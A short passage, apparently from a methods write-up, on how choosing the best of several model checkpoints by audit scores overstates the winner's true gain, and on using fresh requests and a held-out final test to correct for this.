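The experimenter may also use audits to choose the best checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints share a control arm and their true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 600 independent answers for each, the checkpoint with the highest score will appear to lead the average by about 4.4 points, but its true lead will be only about 2.2 points. Choosing response models, penalties or prompts in the same way further inflates the winning score by chance.

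Using new requests for each audit keeps these choices from favouring explainers that happen to suit one set. As with best-of-n, the winner needs one more test, with subjects and requests not used in any of the choices.
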